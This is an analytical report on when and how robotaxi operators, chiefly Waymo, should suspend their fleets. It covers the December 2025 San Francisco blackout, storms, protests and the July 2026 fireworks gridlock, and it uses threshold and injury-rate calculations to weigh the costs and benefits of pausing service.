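It is also unclear how far this decision was Waymo's own. The company said it was acting "proactively", but Lurie reportedly said it had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). After the previous week's jams, Waymo would have found it hard to refuse a request from the mayor, whatever his legal powers.

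In the same week of May 2026, Waymo paused service reactively in Atlanta and in advance in Texas, where it cited "forecasted severe weather", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

### When the threat is to the cars

Waymo suspended service in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025 because demonstrators were attacking its cars. The American Bazaar links the suspension to protests against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.

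An operator's usual data give little warning that a crowd may attack its cars. A car can be driving perfectly, with no requests for remote help waiting, until a crowd surrounds it. The operator has to rely on the police, the news or the time and place of a planned march. Stopping at the kerb is a sensible response to a software fault, but it is risky near a hostile crowd because a parked car is easy to attack. The operator has to move its cars out of the area and refuse rides into it, since otherwise anyone with the app could summon another one. Pausing service in advance is easier to justify for a march than for most storms, because organisers often publish the route and starting time, and keeping cars off a few streets for an afternoon loses few rides.

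### Too late or needlessly

An operator can suspend its fleet too late, after its cars have blocked the streets, or needlessly, when they would have handled the conditions. Lowering the threshold for suspension, such as a number of stalled cars or a forecast depth of rain, brings earlier suspensions but more needless ones.

SFMTA's figures allow a rough calculation. The agency counted 42 incidents in ten hours during the blackout, or 4.2 an hour, and six on the previous Saturday. If those six also fell within ten hours, the ordinary rate is 0.6 an hour. Suppose that every ordinary day is like that Saturday, and that the operator suspends after any hour in which the number of incidents reaches a fixed threshold. If incidents happen independently at these average rates, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of random events) gives these results:

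| Incidents in an hour that trigger a suspension | Needless suspensions a year | Average wait in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 76 | 1.3 hours |
| 4 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 hours |
| 6 | 0.14 | 4.1 hours |

Koopman's rule, taken literally, would require suspending the service at the first incident, which would happen almost every day. Raising the threshold from four incidents to five prevents about 11 needless suspensions a year but delays suspension by about 47 minutes. The actual incidents clustered after dark, so the count would have reached the threshold later in the afternoon than these averages imply.

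A second signal, such as a power cut, can reduce both needless suspensions and delays in suspending. Suppose small power cuts that the cars can handle occur on ten days a year, and the operator suspends when there are two incidents in an hour during a power cut. It would suspend needlessly about seven times a year and take an average of 1.1 hours to suspend in a serious blackout. Both figures are lower than if the operator waited for four incidents with no information about the power. Waymo had information about both the incidents and the power cut by mid-afternoon that Saturday.

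The right threshold for suspending depends on how much is lost from each kind of error. Let *C* be the cost of a needless suspension, *L* the harm from failing to suspend when it was necessary, and *p* the probability that it is necessary. The expected loss is *pL* from carrying on and (1 − *p*)*C* from suspending, so the operator should suspend once *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *C*, it should suspend once *p* exceeds 10%.

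That threshold should fall as a fleet grows. In the queue example, doubling the fleet from 800 cars to 1,600 multiplied the number of cars left waiting by seven, while a suspension would cancel only about twice as many rides. If the harm is proportional to the number of waiting cars, *L* rises from nine times *C* to about 32 times, and the operator should suspend at a probability of about 3%. A threshold that suited Waymo's early fleet could therefore be too high for the fleet it plans for 2027.

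### A late order is harder to carry out

Waiting for more evidence is riskier because a suspension takes time to clear the streets. Waymo lets passengers finish their trips, and every car then has to drive to a depot or find somewhere to park. The operator therefore needs to judge what the streets will be like perhaps an hour after the order.

Stalled cars also block the way out for the rest. Suppose a car must pass 20 junctions to reach its depot. If 1% of junctions are blocked, it has an 82% chance of meeting none of them. At 5% the chance falls to 36%, and at 10% to 12%. A car that meets a blocked junction has to take a longer route or join the queue, where it may block other vehicles.

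In a blackout, cars returning to their depots also create work for remote staff. If 800 cars each cross 20 dark signals and request help at one in ten, they send 1,600 requests. The twenty staff in the earlier example, answering 13.3 a minute, would need two hours to clear them, even if no passenger ordered another ride. At 3 p.m. the staff could have spread that work over a quiet afternoon, but by 5:55 they already had a backlog.

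### How wide, and until when

A suspension should cover every area where cars are exposed to the same cause of failure. A software fault can justify stopping in every city, whereas a flooded district may need only a local closure. Waymo suspended service across San Francisco in December, although only about a third of the city had lost power. That was reasonable, since cars elsewhere in the city relied on the same remote staff and passengers could have sent them into the blackout area.

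The operator also needs a rule for restarting. It can't tell from a parked fleet whether cars would still stall, so it needs outside evidence, such as restored power or receding floodwater, or it can send out a few cars first. The November app notice required both improved road conditions and a clear forecast, which helps prevent the service from stopping and starting with every break in the rain.

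In December, Waymo resumed service on the Sunday except in areas still without power. According to The American Bazaar, 35,000 customers had no electricity that morning. SFMTA mentions reports of further stoppages on the following days while outages continued, so the areas Waymo kept closed may not have included all the affected streets, or the cars may still have been slow at dark traffic signals.

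### No published criteria

No robotaxi operator appears to have published its thresholds for suspending service, such as the number of stalled cars, the length of the queue for help or the severity of a forecast. Waymo has named some of the things it watches, including weather alerts and sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, but not their thresholds. Zoox has promised to run fewer cars when its remote staff are busy, but it hasn't given a number either.

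When Waymo applied to update its California passenger service in 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked for more information on rider safety during "operational disruptions", and Waymo supplied it in May, according to a CPUC letter (2026). Rider safety during a disruption is a narrower issue than when to withdraw the fleet.

Publishing a single fixed threshold might do little good, since a level that suits a dry afternoon could be wrong in a storm. A city could learn more from a drill. Koopman suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, and his co-authors want regulators to require operators to join simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. A drill could replay the afternoon of 20 December, with the calls, requests and power estimates arriving at their original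 times, and record when the person on duty gave the order to suspend.

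## Getting the cars off the road

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, reports of stuck robotaxis peaked after Waymo had suspended service. An operator can stop new bookings instantly, but cars already on the street still have to finish their trips, park and drive back to a depot, and someone has to fetch those that can't move.

### From the last ride to the depot

Refusing new rides is the easiest step. It frees much of the fleet at once, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a rider. It also strands people who have already booked a car, perhaps in a storm or on a dark street.

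The operator must then decide whether riders finish their trips or get out early. Finishing a trip may take the car through the district where others are stalling, but ending it early may leave the rider on an unfamiliar street. In December, Waymo told Smart Cities Dive (2025) that it had completed most active trips before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots.

Some riders' trips must therefore have ended early. The California Public Utilities Commission asked whether the stopped cars had passengers and how those passengers got out. Waymo described its usual practice but didn't say how many cars had passengers. If a car can't proceed, the company tells riders to stay buckled in, though they may leave if they think it best. Support staff also contact the rider when the car's software detects an interrupted trip. A rider stopped in a middle lane may be too frightened to get out,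 as some were on Wuhan's ring roads, and a crew can't tow the car until the rider is safely out.

Empty cars need somewhere to wait. A parked car takes up about 6 metres of kerb, so 800 cars need nearly 5 kilometres, and on a Saturday night other drivers have already taken most of the city's legal spaces. A car that finds no space can keep circling, which adds to traffic, or stop somewhere it shouldn't, such as a bus stop.

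Waymo had its cars park first so that it could bring them back to the depots "in waves". To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose 800 cars return to two depots that can each admit three cars a minute. If all the cars set off together and arrive within 40 minutes, the depots will have admitted 240 of them by then. The other 560 will be queuing in the street, in a line about 2 kilometres long outside each depot. If the operator instead releases six cars a minute from their parking spaces, there is no queue. The last car gets in after two hours and 13 minutes either way, because the two depots together can admit only six cars a minute.

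Some of Waymo's own facilities lost power that afternoon, so cars that reached them could park but presumably not charge.

Finally, people have to recover the cars that can't drive themselves. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks did the 62 manual retrievals it knew of. If each took 45 minutes, including travel, ten crews would have needed more than four and a half hours. Crews also had to drive through traffic jams that the stalled cars had helped cause.

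### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout, and he had encountered the same problem himself. To clear such a jam, the operator may have to free the cars in a particular order. Smith thought this could be difficult if the driving software and the remote staff treat each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

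An agent who handles only the fourth car in a line sees another stopped Waymo ahead and can do little except tell the car to wait. Meanwhile, the front car's request is still unanswered, even though moving that car could free the other three.

Suppose ten cars stand nose to tail, each has requested help, and one agent takes 90 seconds per answer. Working from the front, the agent frees them all with ten answers in 15 minutes. If the agent instead takes the requests in random order, and each car that can't yet move goes to the back of the queue, *n* cars need an average of *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/4 answers. For ten cars, that is 32.5 answers, which take about 49 minutes. The number of wasted answers grows roughly with the square of the number of cars, so a line of 23 would need about 150 answers in total.

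*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymo cars lined up behind one van on Brannan Street in San Francisco, apparently because a double solid line kept them from passing it. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, has seen similar lines. He said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that if the first car doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

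In a single line of cars, the front car usually stops first and requests help first, so answering requests in the order they arrive works well enough. Across several jammed blocks, the order in which cars get help is closer to random, because cars have stalled at different times for different reasons and several agents are picking up requests separately.

Some jams will not clear, no matter what order the operator answers the cars' requests in. If four cars have entered a junction from four directions and each blocks the next, none can go forward until one reverses or somebody removes it. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. It is hard to recognise from any one car's cameras but easy to see on the operator's map of the whole fleet. Software could use that map to work out which car is holding up the most others and put that car's request first.

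Smith also suspected that robotaxi companies in general have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the San Francisco supervisors' hearing in March 2026 that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. It is not clear whether this triage ranks cars by how many others they block.

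### Fire engines, ambulances and buses

In January 2026 Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios reported. The fire department's dispatch records contain three, which SFMTA described in its February filing:

| Dispatch on 20 December | What the Waymo blocked | Calls to Waymo's hotline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
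| 2:18 p.m., PG&E substation | The way in for further fire crews | None listed | Firefighters moved the car themselves |
| 5:14 p.m., near Natoma and 7th Streets | An ambulance | 5:28 and 5:55 p.m. | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m., fire near Grant Avenue | An additional fire crew | 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53 p.m. |

The first crew reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes, so the blocked crew was a reinforcement. The ambulance had no such backup, as far as the filing shows. In the second call about the ambulance, dispatchers asked when a Waymo field team would arrive, so Waymo had evidently accepted the first request 27 minutes earlier. A faster hotline would have saved little time, because the ambulance needed someone nearby who could move the car.

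SFMTA said dispatchers spent most of the time on the city's 31 calls to the hotline on hold, though Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the calls went unanswered. The calls averaged five minutes each, or about three and a half without the 53-minute one. Together they took up about two and a half hours of dispatchers' time between 3 and 8 p.m. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and the fire department had 801 calls for service in 24 hours instead of its usual 507. Most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and waiting on hold left dispatchers less time for them.

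More incidents involved buses and trams than fire engines. In seven of the 42 incidents SFMTA identified, a stalled Waymo blocked a vehicle run by Muni, the city's public transport service. Transit controllers reported more cases verbally, but staff were too busy to write them down.

Waymo and the city disagree about how many cars first responders had to move. Waymo knows of two, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders documented moving a car. Waymo's cars presumably record when someone takes the controls, so its figure may be right for cars that responders drove away. The city's count may also include cars that crews moved in some other way.

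According to SFMTA, firefighters first use hand signals to try to direct a robotaxi that is blocking them. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone, and the company tries to move the car remotely. If that fails too, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it. During a mass incident, the company may be as hard to reach through the speaker as through the hotline. KQED reported that Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the hearing that crews can't always get through to the company by phone and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

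Driving the car away can be quick when someone is there to do it. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer drove it away after a few minutes, and the police later said it had not significantly slowed the response, according to Particle News.

At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper acknowledged that the company "did not perform well" in answering the city's calls. He promised to keep a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company also said it was giving its hotline staff more training and would update its training for first responders on handling stalled cars.

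### Fifty cars in a dead end

San Francisco had a smaller test of crowding in July 2025, five months before the blackout. At dusk one day, a prankster named Riley Walz gathered 50 people at what he called the city's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered Waymos at the same time. Walz made the stunt public that October, according to SFist (2025). *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (Hong, 2026) retold the story in August 2026 without saying when it happened, so readers could mistake it for a more recent event.

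Nobody got in. According to Carscoops, the cars left by themselves after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Hong says a pileup led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, but does not say over how large an area. Both accounts can be true if the cars left on their own while Waymo stopped accepting bookings around the street.

Waymo's booking system evidently had no limit low enough to stop it sending dozens of cars to one dead end. Fifty cars at 7 metres each would make a line 350 metres long. Unless there is room to turn and pass, the cars have to leave in the reverse of the order they arrived. These cars left without much trouble because the way out was open, which it might not have been in a blackout or a crowd.

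### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

A year later, Waymos had no clear way out when more than 100,000 people came to the northern end of San Francisco for a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars got stuck in the show's only parking area, where they blocked parking for hours. Others stood in traffic lanes, and Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* describes cars in long lines and stuck in a roundabout. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some people spent more than three hours behind the cars.

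Waymo would not tell KQED how many of its cars had problems or needed staff to move them. The company said in The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) that some drove off once the traffic cleared and others ran out of charge while waiting. A stationary robotaxi still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these use 4 kilowatts, a car with 12 kilowatt-hours left will go flat in three hours. It then has to be towed, because neither a remote agent nor a firefighter can drive it away. An operator clearing a jam should therefore give priority to cars that are low on charge as well as to those that block others.

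The robotaxis were only part of the problem. Waymo cited unplanned road closures. The transport agency's plan for bus lanes on Chestnut Street did not go ahead. A cyclist quoted in KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* saw no traffic control between Fort Mason and the Civic Center, and a bus passenger told KQED that her bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes. According to Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, Uber sent a letter blaming Waymo for a few key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for riders in the city.

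Mayor Lurie's criticism is harder to dismiss because he has supported Waymo. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, quoted by KQED, he wrote that Waymo's cars were struggling with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began, and that by the end they had blocked key streets and trapped Muni shuttles in the gridlock. If so, Waymo had some time to stop sending cars. The company replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches.

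A limit on the number of cars in one area might have helped, but it would have to account for cars already on their way. Suppose two robotaxis a minute set off for an area ten minutes away, and traffic jams allow only one to leave it every two minutes. Once the first cars arrive, 30 build up in 20 minutes. If the operator stops sending cars when ten are inside, the number still climbs to about 25 because 20 more are already on the road. To prevent this, the operator would have to turn back the empty cars and let passengers out at the edge of the area to walk the rest of the way.

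The limit should also be lower when traffic is heavier. Thirty cars may cause no trouble on an ordinary Saturday, when each leaves within a minute or two, but may be far too many when none can leave. We can't determine a safe number from the prank or the fireworks, and Waymo does not appear to have published one.

### Clearing the streets faster

The most direct remedy is more recovery crews, which work best if they are in place before the streets jam. Operators can position crews ahead of a planned event such as a fireworks show, but not ahead of a substation fire. Lurie wants operators to show that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes. They would also have to prove through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events before deploying their cars, according to EVwire. SFMTA wants each operator to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet.

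California's requirement that hotlines answer within 30 seconds should end most waits on hold, but the person who answers must also be able to send a crew or move the car. A federal bill announced by Representative Kevin Mullin would require a 24-hour hotline and response plans nationwide. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that the bill offers public safety agencies no money for the extra training they would need. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders, but did not endorse the bill.

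Mullin's bill would also let officials geofence an emergency by drawing a boundary on a digital map that robotaxis must not cross. San Francisco already sends operators "avoid the area" messages. It sent two about the Grant Avenue fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and at 5:43 dispatchers were calling about a Waymo that completely blocked the avenue. At the March hearing, the fire and emergency management departments asked Waymo to connect these messages to its software, but Cooper would not commit to it at the hearing.

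A direct connection would save the minutes it takes someone at the company to read a message and act on it. It would help less with cars that are already inside the boundary and need a clear way out, or with cars that have lost their data link. City staff would also have to draw the boundaries carefully, because a large one could cut parked cars off from their depot.

Manual controls may become less useful as fleets add robotaxis that don't have them. San Francisco's police and firefighters have used these controls to move many stalled robotaxis, according to *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). But some newer robotaxis lack them, and Hong reports that federal regulators have cleared Zoox to run a paid service with such cars. If one stops in front of a fire engine and remote staff can't move it, the crew has to wait for a tow truck.

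## What a suspension prevents and what it costs

Once a fleet is off the road, its cars can't hit anyone or block a fire engine, but the people who would have ridden in them still have to travel. Many will go by car with a human driver, who can also crash. Whether a suspension makes a city safer depends on how dangerous the fault is, how safe the robotaxis usually are, and how their passengers travel instead.

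### The case for stopping

An operator that keeps its fleet running after three cars have driven into a work zone can expect more to follow, because the other cars run the same software. The next entry may also be far worse. Waymo's 24 known entries into freeway work zones in 2026 hurt nobody, but the zones contained "construction workers, vehicles and equipment", according to a California DMV spokesman quoted by the Associated Press. A car that reached a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people.

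A suspension also protects people who are nowhere near a robotaxi. During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo was in the way of an ambulance that reached its patient 40 minutes late. The patient had not chosen to ride in a Waymo and could do nothing about the car.

### The case for carrying on

At September's rate, a day without Waymo in California would cancel about 51,000 rides. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) reports an average of about 1.4 passengers per trip, so some 71,000 people would have to change their plans. Most could travel another way, but some would struggle. UC Davis' *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* describes a survey of Californian Uber and Lyft riders in which people without a household car were among the least likely to cancel a trip if ride-hailing was unavailable, probably because they needed to make the journey.

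The more a city relies on robotaxis, the more a suspension hurts. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues that companies should eventually have to be able to meet demand for transport in an emergency, either alone or together. An operator whose cars stop in floods and blackouts would struggle to meet that requirement.

A suspended fleet also stops collecting driving data. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and some faults appear only on public roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 cities encountering situations that they "have no script to handle". Test drives with staff at the wheel can replace some of this data, but not at the same scale.

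If robotaxis usually crash much less often than human drivers, suspending the fleet can also cause more injuries than the fault would have.

### A test for injuries

Let *r* be the robotaxis' usual rate of injury crashes per million miles, *h* the human rate, and *f* the extra rate caused by the fault. Let *s* be the share of the robotaxis' lost miles that humans then drive. For every million miles the fleet would have driven, there will be *r* + *f* injury crashes if it keeps running and *s* × *h* if it stops. A suspension therefore lowers injuries if

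*r* + *f* > *s* × *h*, or equivalently *f* > (*s* × *h*) − *r*.

Suppose, in round numbers, that *h* is 4, *r* is 0.72 (82% lower), and *s* is 0.7. Human drivers would then cause 2.8 injury crashes for each million robotaxi miles withdrawn, so the fault must add more than 2.08 injury crashes per million miles to justify a suspension.

Waymo publishes actual rates on its Safety Impact web page. Through June 2026 its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. With *s* still at 0.7, the fault must add more than 1.97. The answer varies a great deal by city:

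| Place | Waymo's rate (*r*) | Human rate (*h*) | Extra rate needed to justify a suspension (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2.0 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.0 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 3.7 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.8 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.9 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.8 |

A fault that adds two injury crashes per million miles would justify stopping the cars in Phoenix but not in San Francisco, where the alternative is much more dangerous.

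Waymo's cars drove about 362,000 miles a day in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the all-location rates, stopping them for a day when nothing is wrong would cause about 0.7 extra injury crashes, most of them probably minor. Stopping them for four months, as in Wuhan, would cause about 86. Because a needless one-day suspension does little harm, an operator can reasonably be cautious at first, but it needs much better reasons to stay closed for months.

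Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This estimate appears to assume that humans would otherwise drive every mile. If *s* is 0.7, the rate would be closer to one every 12 days.

### Where Waymo's figures come from

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports that they had about 180 crashes that caused injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

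Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. To calculate the human crash rate, its researchers divide the number of cars in police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

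The researchers also raise the human injury rate because police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, Waymo's advantage would be 74%, and a fault would need to add only 1.1 injury crashes per million miles to justify a suspension. Some correction is clearly right, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

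The published comparison counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. Police records treat human-driven cars the same way, so the rule is fair for ordinary driving. But it excludes a crash in which a van swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, and such crashes are a particular danger when dozens of cars have stalled.

Waymo does not yet publish a freeway comparison because it has too few freeway miles, so the figures can't show whether the freeway pauses of 2026 raised or lowered injuries.

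### Outside assessments

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo cars with human drivers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

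The results were weaker in San Francisco, where the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where the rate was 4% above the human one, though from a small sample, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's page gives a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that counts only injury crashes, whereas the IIHS figure also includes crashes that cause only damage, such as dents and broken sensors. A robotaxi's sensors are expensive, so a minor collision can exceed the damage threshold for a police report. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco result may also reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable.

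Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on that study, so it is not fully independent. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newest cars, which implies that those drivers have about a fifth fewer than average. If Waymo's passengers switched to newer cars and *h* fell by a fifth, the *f* needed to justify a suspension would fall from 1.97 to about 1.4.

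Part of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers comes from its cars often driving empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was aboard in 52% of driverless crashes across the industry. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% lower than that of human drivers.

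An analyst judging how well the software drives should correct injury rates for trips with empty seats, but an operator deciding whether to suspend should not. An empty robotaxi has nobody aboard who could be hurt, while the Uber that replaces it always carries a driver.

All of this evidence is about Waymo. According to IIHS, no other American operator publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate *r* for those companies' cars.

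### Old miles and new software

Bryan Reimer objects that the miles Waymo drove in the past are a weak guide to the safety of its current cars. His objection matters most for a suspension, because the latest release may have introduced a fault. If it did, years of safe driving on earlier versions would be little help in judging the danger.

Waymo answers that its mileage has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total. It also points out that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers, because splitting the data makes the results less certain. Waymo says it judges each new release separately, under its internal safety framework, before putting it on the road.

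The published totals support the first part of that answer. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the 271.3 million came in the first half of 2026. At both dates, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. If that benchmark stayed about the same, the reduction for those six months alone would have been between about 81% and 83%. Newer software was therefore about as safe as older software on average.

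But six months covers many releases and 100 million miles, and a bad release might run for only a week before anyone notices. The long record gives a reasonable estimate of *r*, the usual rate, but not of *f*, the number an operator needs after a new kind of failure.

Reimer also told Sataua that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. That may be the right standard for granting new permits, but it doesn't help much in deciding on a suspension, because ordinary human drivers will replace the robotaxis.

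### How passengers travel instead

The value of 0.7 for *s* is a plausible assumption. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars in California had a passenger for about 54% of their miles between August 2023 and December 2025. Uber and Lyft cars also drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so a rider who switches to either replaces the robotaxi's miles almost one for one. A rider who takes their own car replaces only about 54% of them. If 60% of riders switch to Uber or Lyft, 20% drive themselves, and the rest walk, take a bus or stay at home, *s* is 0.6 + (0.2 × 0.54), or about 0.71.

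The UC Davis survey suggests a lower value. Its respondents said that without ride-hailing they would have made 47% of their Uber and Lyft trips by public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and would not have made another 5.8%. If robotaxi riders behaved the same way and all the others drove themselves, *s* would be only about 0.25, and a fault that added 0.3 injury crashes per million miles would be enough to justify stopping. However, the survey dates from 2018 and 2019 and asked what people would do without any ride-hailing, whereas Uber is usually still running when Waymo stops.

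Many Waymo riders already use Uber. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Before then, they had been taking 72% more Uber trips than customers who did not try Waymo. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* found from card data that Uber users who tried Waymo spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo ride and $174 a year later. But Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports Uber's claim that Waymo's arrival in a city increased Uber trips, though Uber has an interest in telling investors this. Even if the claim is true, someone whose Waymo is cancelled late at night will probably open the Uber app.

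At the all-location rates, a suspension lowers injuries even without a fault if *s* is below 0.18. *s* could be that low in a severe storm, when officials tell people to stay at home and most do.

We also don't know whether Uber drivers crash as often as the average driver. Waymo says no public data allows a broad comparison with taxis or ride-hailing. Chen and Shladover compared Waymo with Uber drivers in 2024, but only in San Francisco.

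### Delayed ambulances and unknown risks

The test counts only injury crashes, so it leaves out harm from blocked streets. In the San Francisco blackout, that harm was probably larger than the harm from crashes. The 829 Waymo cars in the area seriously delayed one ambulance that afternoon. If they averaged 60 miles each, they drove about 50,000 miles in total, which gives a rate of 20 delays per million miles. If one delay in five does as much harm as an average injury crash, the delays alone reach the threshold of 4.0 for San Francisco. One ambulance is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it shows that an operator could have had no crashes that day and still had good reason to suspend the fleet.

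The test also gives all injuries equal weight. Waymo's figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, provided the crash involved contact with a Waymo. But many people would give a road worker's injury more weight than a passenger's, because the passenger accepted some risk by ordering the ride.

Nobody knows *f* in the first hours of an incident, so the operator has to estimate it. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, which is 30 times the threshold. Ruling out rates above the threshold of 1.97 would take about 1.5 million miles without an injury, or four days of driving in California. If there is a 10% chance that the fault adds 30 injury crashes per million miles and a 90% chance that it adds none, the average is 3. That is above the all-location threshold, so the operator should suspend the fleet even though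 the cars are probably fine.

Loss of trust is harder to measure, but it can also cause injuries. Suppose a fatal accident during a mass incident drove away 5% of Waymo's riders for a year. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would lose about 10 million miles, and with *s* at 0.7 there would be about 20 extra injury crashes. An unnecessary 18-day suspension of the company's whole fleet would cause as many. An operator that believes strongly in its cars' safety therefore has a reason to stop them early.

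### Closing only part of the service

Most faults are dangerous only in certain places. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, 5% of them on freeways, and a fault causes one injury crash a week, always on a freeway. Across the whole fleet, *f* is 0.25, far too low to justify a full suspension, but it is 5 on freeways and zero everywhere else.

Closing the freeways also keeps many passengers in robotaxis, because the cars can take slower streets. Suppose half the freeway riders accept this and the other half leave, with humans driving 70% of the miles lost. Using Waymo's city-street rates throughout, since it has published none for freeways, and ignoring the extra length of the slower routes, the three choices compare as follows:

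| Choice | Injury crashes a week |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 3.7 |
| Close the freeways only | 2.9 |
| Suspend the whole service | 10.6 |

The partial suspension removes almost all the danger posed by the fault and loses only 2.5% of the fleet's miles. It also lets the company keep earning and collecting data on the roads where the cars work well.

A partial suspension works only if the operator closes the right part of the service. Waymo restricted its cars on faster roads after the San Antonio flood, and a month later one got stuck in Midtown Atlanta. In Wuhan, cars stopped on expressways and at ordinary junctions, and the cause may have been in Baidu's servers, so closing the ring roads might not have prevented another stoppage. It would still have kept passengers out of the most dangerous places to stop. A local closure can also fail when there are too few remote staff, because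 cars elsewhere use the same people.

The operator can choose between a partial and a full suspension by comparing the harm each would do. Let *q* be the probability that it has correctly identified where the fault is dangerous, and let *L* be the harm if it is wrong. A partial suspension is better if the harm it does plus (1 − *q*) × *L* is less than the harm from stopping everything. If a full suspension does 100 units of harm, a partial one does 5 and a wrong diagnosis does 300, the operator needs to be at least 68% sure. It may not be that sure in the first hour, in which case it can stop everything for a day, with few extra injuries, and reopen the unaffected roads once engineers have found the cause.

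### Who pays for a pause

Operators don't publish what a suspension costs them. If the average fare were $20, a day's closure in California would cost Waymo about $1 million in fares. The company would spend less on electricity and cleaning, but it would still have to pay for the cars, depots and most of the staff.

A partial suspension costs less. Waymo's weekly rides in California fell by 13% between April and July 2026, when it was keeping passengers off freeways. At the same fare, the lost rides would be worth about $850,000 a week. But the freeway pause can't explain the whole fall, because rides were no higher in August, after freeway trips had begun to return.

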